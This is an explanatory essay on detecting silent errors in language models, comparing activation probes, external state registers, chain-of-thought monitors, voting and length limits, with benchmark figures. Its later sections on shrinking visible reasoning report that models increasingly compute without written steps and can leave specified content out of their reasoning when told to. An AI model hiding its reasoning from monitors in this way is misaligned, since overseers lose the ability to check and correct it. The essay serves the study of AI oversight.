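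OpenAI's system looks for misaligned or unauthorised behaviour, and Google's probes look for misuse. Both show that a laboratory can read activations from a leading model at scale, but they provide no evidence that a probe can detect a lost count or a wrong sum in such a model. No laboratory appears to have published a test of that in a deployed system.

### Computing the answer outside the model

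When a program can read the input, running the program is usually better than monitoring the model. Lee wrote documents in which five people swap rooms up to 1,000 times, with lines such as "X and Y swapped rooms". Only three of ten models solved all five of the longest documents by reasoning alone. A text-matching rule and a short program solved all 15 documents of every length, and took 0.26 milliseconds for 1,000 swaps. On the permutation puzzles of Guo and colleagues, models were right 76 to 94 percent of the time with access to tools and 17 to 42 percent with written reasoning alone.

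Lee's main proposal, meant for inputs that a program can't easily read, is to have the language model identify each change and an external register keep the state. Five objects have 120 possible orders, so a table with 120 rows and 120 columns gives the result of any two rearrangements in succession. The register looks up one entry per change and makes no rounding errors. If the model identifies every change correctly, the final state is correct, however long the input.

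When activations are available, a small classifier identifies each event from one middle layer. Qwen3.5-0.8B alone gave the right order after two events in only 2 of 299 tests. With the classifier and the register, it processed 299 inputs of 43,687 events each without any misreadings. When activations are not available, the system prompts the model to list the changes in each section of the document. The seven models that Lee tested at every length all solved every room-swap document this way. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the median time for 1,000 swaps fell from 136 to 10 seconds, and the average cost fell from 33 to 15 cents.

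The table shows Lee's results on the hardest level of StateBench, with 30 problems per row.

| Model and input length | Model alone | Model and register | Program written by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, 32,000 tokens | 4 | 30 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Sol, 32,000 tokens | 0 | 30 | 27 |
| GPT-6 Luna, 16,000 tokens | 2 | 29 | 24 |

Opus ran out of its output allowance on 24 of the problems, so its first score is weak evidence of whether it lost track. The other two models rarely ran out but still failed.

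With the register, the system depends completely on the classifier reading each event correctly. In a repeat with 299 new inputs on another machine, the classifier misread only one event, the 278th in its input, and the state for that input was wrong from then on. Lee's safeguard keeps several candidate states whenever the classifier's lead is small. In a replay of 24 misreadings by models with four billion parameters, this prevented the system from presenting any wrong state as certain, but the system could not commit to a single state at 74 to 99.7 percent of positions in long inputs. A 25th misreading had a lead of 260.7, well above the threshold of 188.3, so the safeguard treated it as reliable.

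Free prose is harder still. Lee trained a model with four billion parameters to identify which value someone had changed from a comment in a software project's issue tracker. It was right 68.8 percent of the time, while guessing from how common each value was would be right 61 percent of the time. Lee's company has withheld the trained classifiers and the method for training them, which makes the activation-based results hard for others to reproduce.

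### Reading the reasoning, voting and refusing

A second language model can check the first one's written reasoning. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Safety*, built a monitor that examines each step as it appears and interrupts the model if it finds one of nine kinds of fault, such as a calculation error, a missing condition or a loop. On 450 chains of reasoning, the best version identified the faulty step 87 percent of the time, and the monitor almost never flagged correct reasoning. Subhnil and colleagues' probes were barely better than a fixed guess at locating the failing step. But Wang, Zhou and colleagues' wider collection of reasoning includes chains that attackers deliberately corrupted, and those faults may be easier to spot than a model's own.

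Text monitors do worse when judging the reasoning takes expertise. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a jury of three language models security analyses of computer code, along with the code and the reference answer. The jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. Probes on activations could detect whether an analysis contained steps such as tracing the flow of data, but they had no clear advantage over classifiers that used only the text, which did about as well.

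Repeated sampling requires neither activations nor a second model, but it multiplies the computation needed for every answer and works only if the right answer is the most common one. Suppose all wrong attempts give the same answer. Taking the majority of five attempts would then raise an accuracy of 60 percent to 68 percent, but lower an accuracy of 40 percent to 32 percent. Past a model's counting capacity, where many errors follow a pattern, voting could therefore make a wrong answer look more certain.

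Refusing tasks beyond a measured length is cheap, but the limit has to be much lower than the point where half the answers are wrong. Guo and colleagues model the chance of completing *m* moves without an error as at most

exp(−*m*ε₀ − *gm*(*m* + 1)/2),

where ε₀ is the initial error rate per move and *g* is the amount by which it grows with each move. With ε₀ = 2 percent and *g* = 0.1 percentage points, the formula gives 77 percent for ten moves and 34 percent for thirty. GPT-4o's measured accuracies were 78 and 34 percent. With the same values, the chance falls below one half at 23 moves, but a developer who wanted 95 percent of answers to be right would have to refuse anything longer than two. Limits also go out of date. GPT-4o is an old model, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 followed all of Lee's 1,000-swap documents correctly.

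### When activations are worth reading

Activations are worth reading when a task has an exact answer but code can't extract the inputs. In these cases, it may be better to read the inputs from the activations, as Lee does, than to look for signs that the model's calculation has failed, because the model handles the individual events more easily than their combined effect.

Another reason to use a linear probe is that it needs little computation. A laboratory can run one on every token of a heavily used system, whereas having a second language model check every token would be too expensive. Even if a probe raises many false alarms, the laboratory can use it to select cases for a more expensive check. The probe must still beat signals that need equally little computation, such as the length of the answer or the model's own token probabilities. Several of the probes for whole solutions beat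 those signals only narrowly or not at all.

Activations are also available before the model writes a result. This matters when an error is hard to undo, for instance when an agent is about to delete files based on a count. A text monitor can't check the count until the model writes it down, and can't check it at all if the model never does.

### As visible reasoning shrinks

The last case is becoming more common. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

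One of these properties is the need to write out hard reasoning. Without writing out steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news summary of AISI's results, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* covers a wider range of tasks. It estimates that the tasks Astra completes half the time without written reasoning (chain of thought, or CoT) are roughly 15 to 40 minutes long, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all of several task sets, so the researchers had to add imaginary longer tasks and assume that it would fail them.

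In that study, Astra answered 77 percent of competition mathematics problems correctly, up from 39 percent for GPT-5.5. Its other replies gave a wrong answer and no steps to check. Adding 500 meaningless counting tokens to the prompt raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points, so the model was evidently using the extra positions for computation. The text at those positions was just a row of numbers, so if a step went wrong there, only the activations could show where.

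OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, suggests that the trend will continue. Models with lower perplexity, which predict text more accurately, reason better without written steps. Lowering perplexity is a central aim of pretraining, so ordinary progress makes written reasoning less necessary. Some changes in architecture have the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a post that collects similar evidence, mentions reports that Astra is a looped transformer, which passes each token through the same layers several times. Anyone monitoring such a model's activations would have to choose which pass to read as well as which layer.

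AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* still treated the lack of this ability as a safeguard. The ability matters less for silent failures, such as losing count, because they don't involve concealment. The amount of computation that takes place outside the text matters more for them.

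Existing evidence doesn't establish that probes can replace text monitors. For a 40-minute mathematics problem, researchers don't know in advance which quantities to look for, and nobody has shown that a probe can recover the intermediate results from a model that solves the problem without writing out its steps. AISI thinks no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

### Would the detectors work on larger models?

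The studies of counting, arithmetic and reasoning tested their error detectors on small and mid-sized open models, the largest with about 70 billion parameters. The results may not hold for the systems most people use.

The evidence is mixed on whether probes work better in larger models. Probes for tool-calling errors raised fewer false alarms in 70-billion-parameter models than in small ones, but Yuan and colleagues' mathematics probes did worse on Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B than on the smaller Qwen2.5-3B.

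False alarms also become a bigger problem as models improve, because errors become rarer. If 0.1 percent of 10,000 steps are wrong, a detector with the graph method's error rates gives 9 or 10 true alarms and about 3,700 false ones. Its false-positive rate would have to be below 0.1 percent for half of its alarms to be true, and confirming a rate that low takes more than 3,000 correct runs.

The laboratories could settle the question because they have the activations and already run probes on them. They could easily find failures to test, since GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna solved none of Lee's five 1,000-swap documents by reasoning alone, and a short program can compute the correct state after every swap.
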